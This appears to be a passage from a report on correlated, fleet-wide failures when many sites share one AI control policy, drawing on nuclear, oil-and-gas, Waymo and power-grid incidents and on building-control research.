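The exclusion is also harmless for most of the hardware faults in the study because those faults lie dormant. The unsuitable connectors, for example, would have mattered only if a pipe broke. If that happened at each site once in 1,000 years, independently of the others, two given sites with the defect would need their pumps on the same day about once in 365 million years.

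A control policy is in use all the time, so a fault in it can cause failures without a separate accident at each site. A bad update or a change in the format of sensor data can trigger the fault at every site within one control cycle, which may last seconds or minutes. The low chance of simultaneous accidents then offers no protection. Some policy faults would still cause failures at scattered times, much as the connectors would. For example, a policy might go wrong only when a certain valve sticks, and valves stick at different times.

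The agency's main lesson from fleet events is that plants with similar equipment should share their experience. Sharing works when months pass between the first failure and the next, but if all the sites fail within seconds, a warning from the first arrives too late to help the others.

The agency's exclusion of fleet events therefore suits a single site's risk model but not a fleet operator's. An operator of 100 data centres wants to know how many will be running tomorrow, and fleet events are central to that question. They may also belong in a single site's model if that site relies on other sites for spare capacity, or on a power grid that those sites could disturb.

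### Beta factors from Norwegian oil and gas facilities

Offshore platforms and gas plants use safety instrumented systems to close valves, release pressure and detect fires. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF studied how often parts of these systems fail from a shared cause. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) covers about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six facilities, spanning three or four years at each. The researchers reviewed these with the facilities' staff in meetings lasting three to five days.

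The team focused on dangerous failures that automatic checks miss, such as a valve that fails to close when someone tests it. They counted how many of these failures shared a cause with another failure found at about the same time, and used the counts to suggest new beta factors.

| Equipment | Hidden failures | Of which in shared events | New beta factor | Earlier beta factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
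| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves, which release pressure | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

The new values are two to four times the old ones, yet they are lower than the raw counts imply. For shutdown valves, the raw count of 68 out of 279 gives 24 percent, but the new value is 12 percent. The difference comes from the choice of estimator, which the team illustrates with level transmitters. These had 54 hidden failures, 13 of them in three shared events that disabled nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives 24 percent, but the largest event dominates that figure. Treating each event as if it had disabled only two transmitters gives 6 out of 47, or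 13 percent. The team's preferred method accounts for the share of a group that each event disabled, and gives 18 percent, assuming each group contained nine transmitters.

Hauge and colleagues then adjusted the results by judgment and settled on 15 percent for all process transmitters. For fire dampers, their preferred method gave 37 percent, which they reduced to 20 percent.

The earlier values were too low mainly because they rested on expert judgment and figures from the nuclear industry, with little operating data from oil and gas. Working practices may also have kept the real rate high. At one facility, six fire dampers on the same air inlet failed a test, and the same six failed again two years later. Staff did not investigate the cause further. Staff sometimes ran a slow valve repeatedly until it passed, which left the underlying fault in place.

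The team counted two valves with the same fault as a shared failure even if the valves belonged to different safety functions. This tends to raise the estimate and may explain part of the increase. Even so, all seven new values exceed 10 percent, the maximum the IEC 61508 checklist allows for sensors and valves.

The averages hide large differences between facilities. For shutdown valves, the estimated beta factor ranged from 5 percent at one facility to 40 percent at another. At one facility every hidden fire-damper failure was part of a shared event, while others had no shared events for some types of equipment. A company that uses an average from other companies' plants could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

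The study has no beta factor for logic solvers, the parts of a safety system most similar to a control policy. The facilities had not labelled them separately in their maintenance systems, so staff often recorded a logic failure under the valve or sensor connected to the solver. The data still include a few software faults. In one case, two blowdown valves failed to open because of a software error, but the team classed this only as a potential shared failure.

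The new values also do not measure how faults spread between sites. The team generally did not find identical shared failures at several facilities, and suggests this may be because it had little data. SINTEF has since revised its beta factors in its *PDS data handbook* (2021), using much more operating experience. The 2015 study still shows how far assumed values can differ from experience.

### Estimates from US reactors

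Rates of shared failure at US reactors have fallen. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) contains the latest full set of published estimates, which use data from 2006 to 2020. Ma and Kvarfordt start with general values for all equipment, based on failures from 1997 to 2015, and adjust them for each component's own record. These general values are about half those based on failures from 1991 to 2005.

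| Share of failure events that disable | 1991–2005 data | 1997–2015 data |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two components | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| All three of three | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| All four of four | 0.5% | 0.25% |

These are alpha factors, which have to be converted to beta factors before we can compare them with the Norwegian figures. For a pair of components, the newer data imply that 40 of every 1,020 component failures are shared, a beta factor of about 4 percent, compared with 11 to 20 percent in Norway. The older US data give about 8 percent, close to the 5 to 7 percent that the Norwegian industry had been using.

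Some of this difference probably comes from the equipment and the counting rules. Shared failures also vary widely within the US data. When one of a pair of motor-driven pumps fails to start, the other also fails in about 1 percent of events. For a pair of the moving screens that keep debris out of cooling water, extreme conditions outside the plant block both screens in about 15 percent of events.

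In *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) examine such conditions across all types of equipment. When extreme environmental stress causes a failure in a pair of components, it disables both in about 22 percent of events, roughly ten times the general value. They argue that because these failures do not occur at random, analysts should model them as consequences of the storm or debris that caused them. A fleet operator could treat a heat wave the same way, by calculating what the policy would do at every site that day. They also find that about a quarter of the US estimates for specific causes are too uncertain to be useful.

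Instead of the general values, Ma and colleagues recommend a newer set that starts from separate values for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and other equipment. It lowers the estimates for pumps and generators by 10 to 70 percent, but raises some valve estimates to as much as double. The next update, with data from 2011 to 2025, was planned for 2026.

None of these figures measures the risk to a fleet. Ma and Kvarfordt explain that the US database counts a failure as common-cause only if it affects two or more components in the same system at the same plant. If a design mistake disabled one pump at each of five plants, the database would count five independent failures, which would make shared failures look rarer.

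### Cracked pipes in France's standardised reactors

France built its reactors in series, with a common design for each series, and one company, EDF, operates them. In October 2021, EDF inspected Civaux 1, one of four 1,450-megawatt reactors in the N4 series, as part of its ten-yearly checks. Ultrasonic tests returned suspicious echoes from welds in the pipes that inject cooling water into the reactor after a major leak. EDF shut the neighbouring Civaux 2 in November to make the same checks early, and found similar echoes.

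In December, laboratory analysis of pipe sections from Civaux 1 revealed stress corrosion, in which mechanical stress and chemical attack together crack the metal. EDF then shut the two other N4 reactors, at Chooz. Penly 1, a 1,300-megawatt reactor of a different design, also had cracks. By the end of January 2022 all five reactors were out of service, according to the French regulator ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon detected on Civaux 1 and 2, Chooz B2* (2022). The following month, ASN's *Stress corrosion phenomenon* listed six more reactors at four other sites.

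About a third of France's reactors went offline for inspections and repairs between 2021 and 2023, according to EnergyMarketPrice's *Potential defects identified in French nuclear reactors* (2025). EDF first estimated that it would lose about 1 terawatt-hour of electricity by the end of 2021 from the outages at Civaux and Chooz, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Counting the cost of cracking*. That estimate leaves out most of the loss, because the longer and more widespread shutdowns came later. At full power, the four N4 reactors alone produce almost 1 terawatt-hour a week.

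The cracks weakened the pipes, but the reactors went offline together because EDF stopped them for inspection and repair, not because the pipes all failed at once. A shared defect can cause a simultaneous outage even if it has not yet caused an accident anywhere. An operator that finds a dangerous fault in the AI policy controlling its plants could face the same choice, and might have to withdraw the policy from every site on the same day. ASN had warned in 2013 that the electricity system needed enough spare capacity to cope with a problem common to several reactors.

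Standardisation helped to spread the defect. EDF's investigation found that the main factors were the shape of the pipes and the stresses that heat and pressure put on them, which are largely the same across reactors of one series. The steel was also less resistant to this kind of cracking than engineers had expected.

The reactors also shared a weakness in how EDF inspected them. ASN explains that the ultrasonic method was designed to find cracks from repeated heating and cooling, and was less effective at detecting stress corrosion. Earlier inspections at both Chooz reactors had picked up echoes, but EDF had classed them as spurious. A fleet of AI-controlled plants would have a similar problem if every site relied on the same test to approve its policy, because a test that missed a fault at one site would miss it at all of them.

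But standardisation also made the defect much easier to trace. Once EDF had found cracks at Civaux 1, it knew which other reactors to check first and had a reason to look again at the echoes from Chooz. If the four reactors had had different pipes, EDF would have learned little about the rest from the discovery at one. EDF then developed a better ultrasonic method that could measure crack depth, and used it across the fleet.

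Similarity of design was still an incomplete guide to which pipes would crack. At Penly 1, EDF later found a crack that extended around about a quarter of a pipe and was 23 millimetres deep in a wall 27 millimetres thick. Nuclear Engineering International reports that EDF had considered that pipe unlikely to crack because of its shape. But builders had repaired the weld twice during construction, which a ranking by design could not capture. An operator whose plants share a policy should likewise start with the sites most similar to the first failure, but check others too.

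## Why sites with the same policy make the same mistake

If training puts a mistake into a control policy, every site that installs the policy gets the same mistake, much like the copied design faults in the nuclear records. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) lists several ways a learned system can fail without an attacker. It may meet conditions that were missing from its training and testing, its reward may not match what the designers wanted, or noise and corruption may spoil its inputs. Errors in the simulator used for training can also cause failures. The building studies below all involve learned models, mostly in simulation, and the best real-world evidence comes from driverless cars.

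Suppose a company has ten data centres in one region, all running the same cooling policy. Every few minutes, the policy sets how many chillers each site runs. The hottest day in its training data reached 36°C, and three chillers per site were enough. Then a heatwave brings 42°C to the whole region, and a fully loaded site needs four.

### Conditions missing from the training data

In the simplest case, the policy receives a correct reading of 42°C. A neural network produces an output for any input, but training doesn't ensure a good output when the input is far outside the range of the training data. Since three chillers were always enough before, the network may well keep three running.

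All ten sites have the same weather and the same weights, so they will probably make the same choice. Whether they overheat depends on local conditions. Three chillers are enough for a half-empty data centre but not for a full one. A site in a cooler region has the same fault, but it won't be visible that day.

*Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Wang and Dong, 2025) describes a learned policy that ran for three months in a student office in Syracuse, New York. The policy saved an estimated 31 percent of the energy, but it shut off the cooling on a March day that was warmer than any in its training data. If other offices in Syracuse had run the same policy, many of them would probably have lost their cooling that day too.

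Models trained in one season can be badly wrong in another. In *ADAPT*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained several models on summer data from a simulated Chinese office and tested them on winter data. Two conventional data-driven models had room temperature errors of 43 and 45 percent of the average value. A newer type of network reduced the error to 16 percent, and adding an equation for heat flow reduced it to 12 percent. The equation also helped when they moved models of a simulated data centre between Stockholm and Arizona. But it doesn't cover humidity, which affects cooling towers because they work by evaporation, so a humid heatwave could still cause large errors.

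More varied training data also helps. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (Yu, Schreck and colleagues, 2025) simulated learned control in London, New York, Beijing, Hong Kong and Singapore. Policies trained in cities with more variable temperatures transferred better to other cities. A fleet operator could therefore train on data from many climates, though a record-breaking heatwave would exceed anything the local sites had recorded.

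A policy can also create unfamiliar conditions itself. Raisch, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *Very Exciting*, trained a neural network on 64 simulated houses to predict indoor temperatures. They then used the same network, unchanged, to control heating in 32 other simulated houses with the climates of Munich, Amsterdam and Bratislava. The controller searched for the heating plan with the best predicted result.

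A thermostat normally keeps rooms close to their target, so ordinary records contain little about what happens when the heating runs hard or stays off for hours. When the controller tried such plans, the predictions were wrong. Raisch and colleagues then trained networks on data from the same 64 houses with the heating deliberately ramped up and down. For comparison, they also tested a conventional controller and a simple linear model refitted every day to each house's own data. The penalty in the table combines discomfort and heating use.

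| Controller | Average penalty | Houses where it beat the conventional controller |
|---|---|---|
| Best shared network trained on ordinary records | 4,597 | 3 of 32 |
| Best shared network trained on varied heating | 607 | 32 of 32 |
| Linear model refitted to each house | 649 | 32 of 32 |
| Conventional controller | 964 | – |

The first network made the same kind of mistake in almost every house, but the effect varied. The three houses where it did well were all in Amsterdam, which has a mild climate, and had good insulation. In one poorly insulated house in Munich, its penalty was nine times that of the conventional controller.

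Testing accuracy on data from normal operation would not have revealed the problem. On that data, the networks trained on ordinary records had average errors below 0.1°C, smaller than those of any network trained on varied heating. An operator who approved models by that test would have chosen the worst controllers for the whole fleet.

### An objective that rewards the wrong thing

The heatwave could also expose a fault in the objective, the formula that scores the policy's results during training. A typical objective for cooling penalises energy use and deviation from a target temperature.

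Suppose the penalty is the square of the deviation, d, plus a weight w times the energy used. If each extra degree of cooling takes an amount of energy k, and the room would be D degrees too hot without any cooling, the total penalty is

d² + wk(D − d).

The objective is smallest when d = wk/2, where d is how many degrees the room is above its target. If wk is 2 on a normal day, the best policy under this objective keeps the room 1°C above target. Chillers become less efficient in extreme heat, which raises k. If k doubles, the best policy lets the room run 2°C above target. Every site therefore runs hotter when it has the least margin, even though the readings are correct and the training has worked. Sites with more efficient chillers have a smaller k and stay closer to the target.

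Training a separate policy for each site doesn't fix a bad objective, because every policy is trained on the same one. *Building2Building* scaled the energy penalty to each type of building and climate so that one weight would represent a similar trade-off everywhere, but this did not fully work. With a high weight, the policy for small offices saved energy by turning the heating and cooling off, while temperatures in medium-sized offices changed little. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues also warn that a cost function tuned to one building does not carry over directly to another.

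Raisch and colleagues found a more extreme example when they made comfort ten times as important in the formula. The median penalty for the linear models was still below 900, but in a quarter of the houses it exceeded 800,000, probably because the controller could now make large changes and the heating began to swing back and forth. The shared setting was enough to make many houses fail, even though each had a model fitted to it.

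### Simulator errors that the policy learns

To prepare for the heatwave, the company could train its policy in a simulator that includes 42°C days. But suppose the simulator assumes that the air entering each chiller's condenser, which releases heat outdoors, is as warm as the air at the nearest weather station. On a still day, hot exhaust can collect on the roof and flow back into the intakes, making the air there several degrees hotter than the simulator assumes. Trained in this simulator, the policy would wrongly learn that three chillers are enough at 42°C.

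Sites whose policies were trained in that simulator make the same mistake when the air is still and their roofs are crowded with equipment, even if each site's policy has its own weights. A site with widely spaced equipment or a steady wind may not be affected.

The Syracuse office had a simulator error too. Jiang and colleagues had trained the policy in a learned simulator that overestimated the room temperature, so the policy overcooled the real room.

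Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a policy can depend on its simulator. They trained one policy in a single simulated room and another in many rooms that varied in 25 properties, such as insulation and heat-pump performance. Compared with a conventional controller with a fixed target, the first policy cut costs by about 73 percent in its training room but only about 18 percent in a room with different properties. The policy trained on varied rooms cut costs by 70 percent in the first room and 60 percent in the second.

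Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's properties during training, protects against wrong values for those properties but not against anything the simulator leaves out. If no simulated roof has recirculating exhaust, training on a thousand of them will not prepare the policy for it.

### Sensors and data preparation

Engineers often filter out implausible readings because sensors fail. Suppose the policy would run four chillers at 42°C, but the company's software treats any outdoor temperature above 40°C as a fault and repeats the last accepted value. The policy then receives 40°C all afternoon and runs too few chillers. The filter may have worked well for years, but it fails at every site within about the same hour.

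A broken sensor usually affects one site, but a type of sensor that reads low in strong sunlight affects every site that uses it. Comparing the sites might not reveal the error, because their readings would agree. An outside source, such as a weather service, would be a better check. Installing different policies would not help if they all received the same filtered data.

A sensor can be accurate but measure the wrong temperature for the controller's purpose. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes a test in a real house where the model used the temperature of air returning to the heating system, while the thermostat used its own sensor elsewhere. The mismatch added noise to the data the controller was learning from. If a supplier made the same choice in its standard software, every customer's model could learn from the wrong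 temperature, though the size of the error would depend on where each building's sensors were.

### Whether tuning each site removes shared errors

*Building2Building* compared shared and separate policies on 100 simulated houses. Policies trained separately for each house performed consistently well. A shared policy, trained on other houses, controlled most of the 100 adequately but failed at a few. Giving it basic facts about each house, such as floor area and year of construction, improved the typical result but did not prevent the failures.

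Some shared policies transfer much better. *LC-Opt* (2025) trained a policy on a small simulated liquid-cooling system and applied it to larger ones. The policy kept temperatures within the ideal range, and did so more consistently than a controller based on standard industry rules. A larger system built from similar parts is probably an easier test than a house with different insulation and climate.

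Training a separate policy for each site can correct errors that come from differences between sites but leave those that come from the shared method. In another *Building2Building* test, the team trained separate policies for eight houses, with a fixed temperature target and no energy penalty. All eight beat a conventional controller in one season but lost to it in the other, with a median penalty about three times as high. The policies had different weights but shared a training algorithm and its settings.

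The evidence on fine-tuning, which adjusts a shared model with a little local data, is mixed. Raisch and colleagues did not test it but cite earlier work in which it did not always improve predictions. Their linear models show that fitting to local data can avoid a shared network's mistake, but also that one bad setting can undo the benefit.

In the heatwave example, tuning would help a site with unusual chillers on ordinary days, but it would not prepare any site for 42°C if none had ever recorded that temperature. Tuning could therefore reduce total failures while increasing the proportion that sites share, as better fans raised the beta factor in the earlier example.

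### Waymo's cars in construction zones

Alphabet's Waymo runs the best-documented fleet of vehicles that share learned software. Its cars use the same AI on freeways as in cities, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo will now drive on Bay Area freeways and in San José* (2025). Waymo extended and tested the system on private tracks and in simulation, with thousands of synthetic scenarios, and carried employees on freeways for more than a year before opening freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

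On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled all 3,871 vehicles in its fleet. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the recall filing described more than a dozen entries into closed work zones.

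According to the filing quoted by Freedom Bunker, the cars may have put too much priority on avoiding other hazards, or they may have failed to recognise the construction zone. A wrong priority resembles a bad objective, while a failure of recognition could come from gaps in the training data. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said in WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that an automated car can identify everything on a road but often can't understand the context.

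Waymo updated the software and resumed freeway rides in July. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three cars then entered another construction zone on 5 November. The next day, a car on a different freeway tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It said the new incidents had come after Waymo took corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

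Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them (the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin). As with France's cracked pipes, the precaution affected many more places than the failures, which involved a few cars in one part of California.

Three cars in one closure suggest a shared weakness, but an analyst can't estimate how strongly the cars' failures are correlated without also knowing how many Waymo cars reached the closure and avoided it. Waymo called the episodes largely isolated and said that the November construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions.

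According to Waymo figures reported by Potter, the fleet has 82 percent fewer injury-causing crashes and 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human-driven vehicles. The San Francisco Standard describes an earlier, peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles in which the cars had 92 percent fewer crashes with pedestrians than human drivers. These results are consistent with the construction-zone failures because averages over millions of miles mostly reflect ordinary driving. A policy can be much safer than people on average even if many copies of it share a rare fault.

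Many of the cars have also had trouble in other conditions. CBS News reports that Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after several passed stopped school buses, and paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because cars were entering flooded streets.

### When every car needs help at once

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stalled in the streets. The cars can ask remote staff for help when the software is uncertain. Requests surged during the outage, and although each may have been reasonable, the cars all depended on the same staff.

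Such a system can jam quickly even if its staff normally have plenty of time to spare. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and ten remote staff, who each take a minute to answer a request. Together they can handle 600 requests an hour. On a normal day, each car sends one request every five hours, so the fleet sends 200 an hour.

Suppose that in a power cut each moving car sends three requests an hour. If all 1,000 cars kept moving, they would send 3,000 requests an hour. But cars that are waiting for an answer send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once only 200 cars are moving, because those 200 send 600 requests an hour, which is as many as the staff can answer. The other 800 are stuck waiting for an answer, which takes about 80 minutes on average.

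Doubling the staff would get 400 cars moving and cut the wait to about half an hour. Keeping nearly the whole fleet moving would take about 50 people, and most of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Software that needs confirmation less often would also help.

Data centres that share a cooling policy could face the same problem. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the policy that Trane tested in commercial buildings hands control back to the building's ordinary rules when it has no safe action. With a similar fallback, all ten data centres might hand back control within minutes of one another in a heatwave. The ordinary rules may be able to run each site without help, but if an engineer has to check the settings at each handover, a support team that normally deals with one site at a time would have ten waiting.

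### How far cars resemble plants

Waymo's cars and a fleet of plants share a weakness, because conditions in which the policy fails can affect many copies of it at once. The cars are probably more alike than most plants, since they share software and have similar sensors. Data centres differ in their chillers and layout, and most building policies still have separate weights.

The trigger for a mistake may affect more plants at once than it would cars in a fleet. A closed lane affects only the cars that reach it, so the first few mistakes can serve as a warning for the rest of the fleet, whereas a heatwave can affect every plant in a region on the same afternoon.

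A car in trouble can often stop, although it may then block traffic or be in danger itself. If a data centre stops its cooling, it keeps getting hotter until the servers shut down. However, most cooling policies only choose settings for lower-level controllers, which can reject a dangerous command. A building also usually heats up over minutes, which leaves more time to respond than the seconds available in a car at freeway speed.

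Mistakes by cars are also easier to notice. Video of the Waymo car that tried to pass the highway patrol drew more than 3.3 million views, according to Freedom Bunker, while a building may waste energy for months before anyone notices. Waymo has records from many millions of miles, whereas *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites only two live field experiments as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling. So although the cars show how a shared policy can fail across a fleet, their failure rates can't be applied to plants.

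## Identical responses on a shared power grid

A data centre that switches to its own generators when the grid voltage dips protects its servers and has little effect on anyone else. If dozens of data centres switch in the same second, the grid suddenly has far more power than it needs. Each site's action can be sensible on its own, unlike in the heatwave example, where the shared policy chose a wrong action at each site. The combined effect can still be harmful, and a test at one site won't reveal the problem.

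The three main cases below come from official reports on solar inverters and data-centre power supplies. The equipment in these cases followed fixed settings rather than a learned policy, but a fleet of plants running one AI policy could respond just as uniformly to a change in voltage, frequency or price.

### How a grid stays in balance

A grid stores very little energy, so supply has to match demand from second to second. Large generators spin in step, at a speed that sets the grid's frequency, which is 60 Hz in North America and 50 Hz in Europe. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls, and the reverse happens when supply exceeds demand. The frequency is nearly the same across the whole grid, so every device that measures it receives the same signal at about the same time, even without an internet connection.

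Voltage varies more from place to place than frequency does. If a large load disconnects, less power flows through the nearby lines, and the local voltage rises along with the frequency. If the load returns all at once, both fall.

Grid operators keep reserves for sudden losses of power supply. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) describes how these reserves work in North America, where NERC sets the reliability standards. Automatic reserves stop the resulting fall in grid frequency, and then the operator of the affected area brings in more generation to restore it. Each area holds enough reserves to cover its largest single loss. If the loss is much larger than the grid can handle, automatic equipment starts cutting off customers.

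This rule works well when plants fail independently. A hundred solar plants of 12 megawatts (MW) each need hardly any reserve if they fail one at a time. If they all stop together, the grid loses 1,200 MW, about the output of a large power station, and the operator may not have planned for that.

### California's solar inverters in 2016

On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire reached a group of major power lines in Southern California and caused 15 short circuits, or faults. The most serious occurred at 11:45 on a 500-kilovolt line, and protective equipment cleared it in about 42 milliseconds, as intended. Solar plants across the region still reduced their output by 1,178 MW, even though the fault had not cut any of them off.

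About 700 MW of solar generation stopped because inverters, which convert a solar panel's direct current into the grid's alternating current, miscalculated the grid's frequency. The fault briefly distorted the voltage wave they were measuring, so they registered less than 57 Hz, although the true frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. Their settings made them disconnect within 10 milliseconds at 57 Hz and stay off for about five minutes.

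The setting came from a NERC standard, which listed 57 Hz as the frequency for an "instantaneous trip". Many manufacturers took this to mean that inverters had to disconnect at that frequency. NERC recommended clarifying that inverters may disconnect if necessary to protect the equipment, but don't have to.

Another 450 MW was lost from inverters that paused when local voltage fell below 90 percent of normal, then took about two minutes to return to full output. About 100 MW more disconnected because of excess current, which the manufacturers had not yet explained.

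The manufacturer of the inverters that misread the frequency agreed to add a five-second delay before they disconnect. This inexpensive fix works because the distortion from a fault lasts a small fraction of a second. The pauses at low voltage are harder to eliminate. At least one manufacturer indicated that 40 percent of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to do so. NERC's task force also simulated a future grid with much more solar power and found that one fault could expose about 7,200 MW of it to voltages low enough to cause a pause. The task force recommended that inverters that pause restore their output within five seconds.

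Once the operators knew what to look for, they found more cases, bringing the total to 11 between August 2016 and May 2017. Similar losses have continued. WECC, which oversees reliability on the western grid, lists four disturbances between March and June 2024, including one that stopped 1,046 MW of solar and wind power.

### Germany's 50.2 Hz rule

Germany discovered its generators' shared shutoff setting before it caused a blackout. Döring, of the consultancy Ecofys, traces the problem to requirements introduced in 2005 and 2006, which made generators on the low-voltage network switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. A high frequency means the grid has too much power, so switching off a small generator helps slightly. Solar power was negligible at the time, so there was little reason to worry about all the panels switching off together.

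By 2011, about 9 gigawatts of German solar power could have switched off at once on a sunny day, according to the German economics ministry's *Grid-related ancillary services*. The reserves of the whole connected European grid could cover only 3 gigawatts.

For example, if a surplus of 2 GW had pushed the frequency to 50.2 Hz, losing 9 GW of solar power would have created a shortage of 7 GW. If the same solar capacity were divided into ten groups of 0.9 GW, each disconnecting at a slightly higher frequency than the last, the first three groups would remove 2.7 GW. This would leave a shortage of 0.7 GW, and the other seven groups would stay on. The thresholds must be far enough apart for the frequency to respond to one group's disconnection before it reaches the next group's threshold.

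FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by network operators and the solar industry, recommended that some existing systems switch off at different frequencies and that others reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. It assigned the switch-off frequencies by inverter type, so units of one type would still switch off together, but each type would be only part of the total.

The retrofit covered about 315,000 systems larger than 10 kilowatts (kW). FNN estimated its cost at €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €550 per system. Much of the work required site visits, because engineers could often update only the largest systems remotely. The government made the retrofit compulsory in 2012, and Germany had retrofitted 200,000 systems by August 2014, according to pv magazine (2014). The work ran late partly because network operators, owners, installers and manufacturers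 all had to take part.

Since 2018, new solar inverters across Europe have had to reduce their output gradually. The news service Clean Energy Wire reports that this has helped stabilise the frequency in some incidents.

Germany had a similar problem at low frequencies. BMWi found that generators with a total capacity of 27 GW would shut down if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, just when the grid was short of power. They included wind farms, biomass plants and small hydroelectric stations, but this mix of technologies gave no protection because they all shared the same threshold. A company that runs different AI models at its sites could have the same weakness if the models all follow one rule for disconnecting from the grid.

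### Virginia's data centres

At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a power line from lightning failed in Virginia and caused a lasting short circuit. Most faults on power lines clear quickly, so automatic equipment tries reconnecting a line a few times before leaving it disconnected. On this line it tried several times from each end, so the line faulted six times in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted less than 70 milliseconds, but the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

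Data centres have batteries that can carry the servers through short voltage dips. But NERC's *Incident Review* found that many also had a control that typically moved the site to backup power after three dips within a minute. The site then stayed on backup power until staff reconnected it by hand. Three dips in a minute are a reasonable warning of a longer outage, so the transfer is a sensible precaution for a single data centre.

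About 1,260 MW of demand disappeared from the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres, and most of it didn't return for hours. The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, but the voltage reached 7 percent above normal and operators had to bring it down.

NERC advised utilities to consider these controls when they set up automatic reconnection, and to agree limits on how fast large customers may return, because demand that returns all at once can be as disruptive as demand that disappears. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026) reports that Dominion, the local utility, now requires large data centres to show that they can stay connected through at least six reconnection attempts, matching the number of faults in the 2024 event.

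The losses have nevertheless grown. Another transfer of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026, according to PJM, which operates the regional grid. A single line failed, and data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The loss of that demand raised the voltage, which caused data centres drawing another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The first wave was a common-cause failure and the second a cascading one. Demand across PJM's area fell by about 3,800 MW, or nearly 4 percent, and operators restored the balance within nine minutes. A rule about repeated dips would not have prevented the second wave, because high voltage triggered it.

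Regulators are replacing advice with requirements. In May 2026, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026) asked utilities to collect the protection settings of data centres and study how the centres would respond to faults, but the request was not binding. FERC, the US energy regulator, then ordered NERC to write mandatory standards for such loads by the end of the year, in *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026). Limits on when data centres may disconnect are due in 2027.

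In November, PJM (2026) announced a plan that would require data centres of 50 MW or more to stay connected through ordinary disturbances and give existing ones a year to comply. A September draft by Egan and Choi would require a site's demand to return to at least 90 percent of its earlier level within two seconds of the voltage recovering from a deep dip.

The draft lets cooling equipment disconnect if the voltage falls below 35 percent of normal. The voltage fell as low as 25 percent in the 2024 event, so a similar event could still stop many chillers at once. Their controllers, including any shared AI policy, would determine whether they also restarted together.

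A common standard also carries some of the risk that Germany had to correct. If every data centre disconnects exactly at the permitted limit, a disturbance slightly beyond it will disconnect them all. The standard would work better as a minimum, with owners setting different thresholds beyond it where their equipment allows.

### When many sites follow the same price

Shared prices can cause a similar problem over hours instead of seconds. Suppose a town uses 500 MW at 6 pm and 450 MW at 9 pm, and the utility charges less for power at 9 pm. Each of 100 sites has a battery that can shift 1 MW of demand from 6 pm to 9 pm. If 25 sites do this, demand is 475 MW at both times, the lowest peak possible. If all 100 do, demand at 9 pm rises to 550 MW, 10 percent above the original peak.

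A policy trained at one site could easily miss this, because one site's 1 MW is too little to change the price. If the utility sets each day's prices from the previous day's demand, 6 pm becomes the cheap hour the next day and all 100 sites move their demand back to it. The peak can keep switching between the two hours even if no site's policy makes an error by its own objective.

One remedy is for each site to move its demand with a probability of one in four. On average 25 sites move, with a standard deviation of about four, so demand at 9 pm usually stays between 466 and 484 MW. The sites don't need to communicate, but whoever sets the probability must know roughly how many there are. If 300 sites used the same rule, about 75 would move and the new peak would be 525 MW. The rule also means that three quarters of owners miss the lower price on any given night.

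### Random delays and coordination

Electric cars show the effect of timing more clearly. Suppose 10,000 cars each draw 7 kW for two hours, and electricity is cheap from midnight to 6 am.

| Charging rule | Peak demand | Last car finishes |
|---|---|---|
| Every car starts at midnight | 70 MW | 2 am |
| Each car starts at a random time between midnight and 4 am | 35 MW | 6 am |
| Three equal groups start at midnight, 2 am and 4 am | 23 MW | 6 am |

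With random starts, the peak is N × P × d/T, where N is the number of cars, P is the power each one draws, d is the charging time and T is the length of the period over which they start. This holds as long as T is at least as long as d. Doubling T from four hours to eight would halve the peak again, but some cars would not be ready until 10 am. Chance adds little to the peak in a fleet this large, because about 5,000 cars are charging at any moment between 2 and 4 am, with a standard deviation of only 50.

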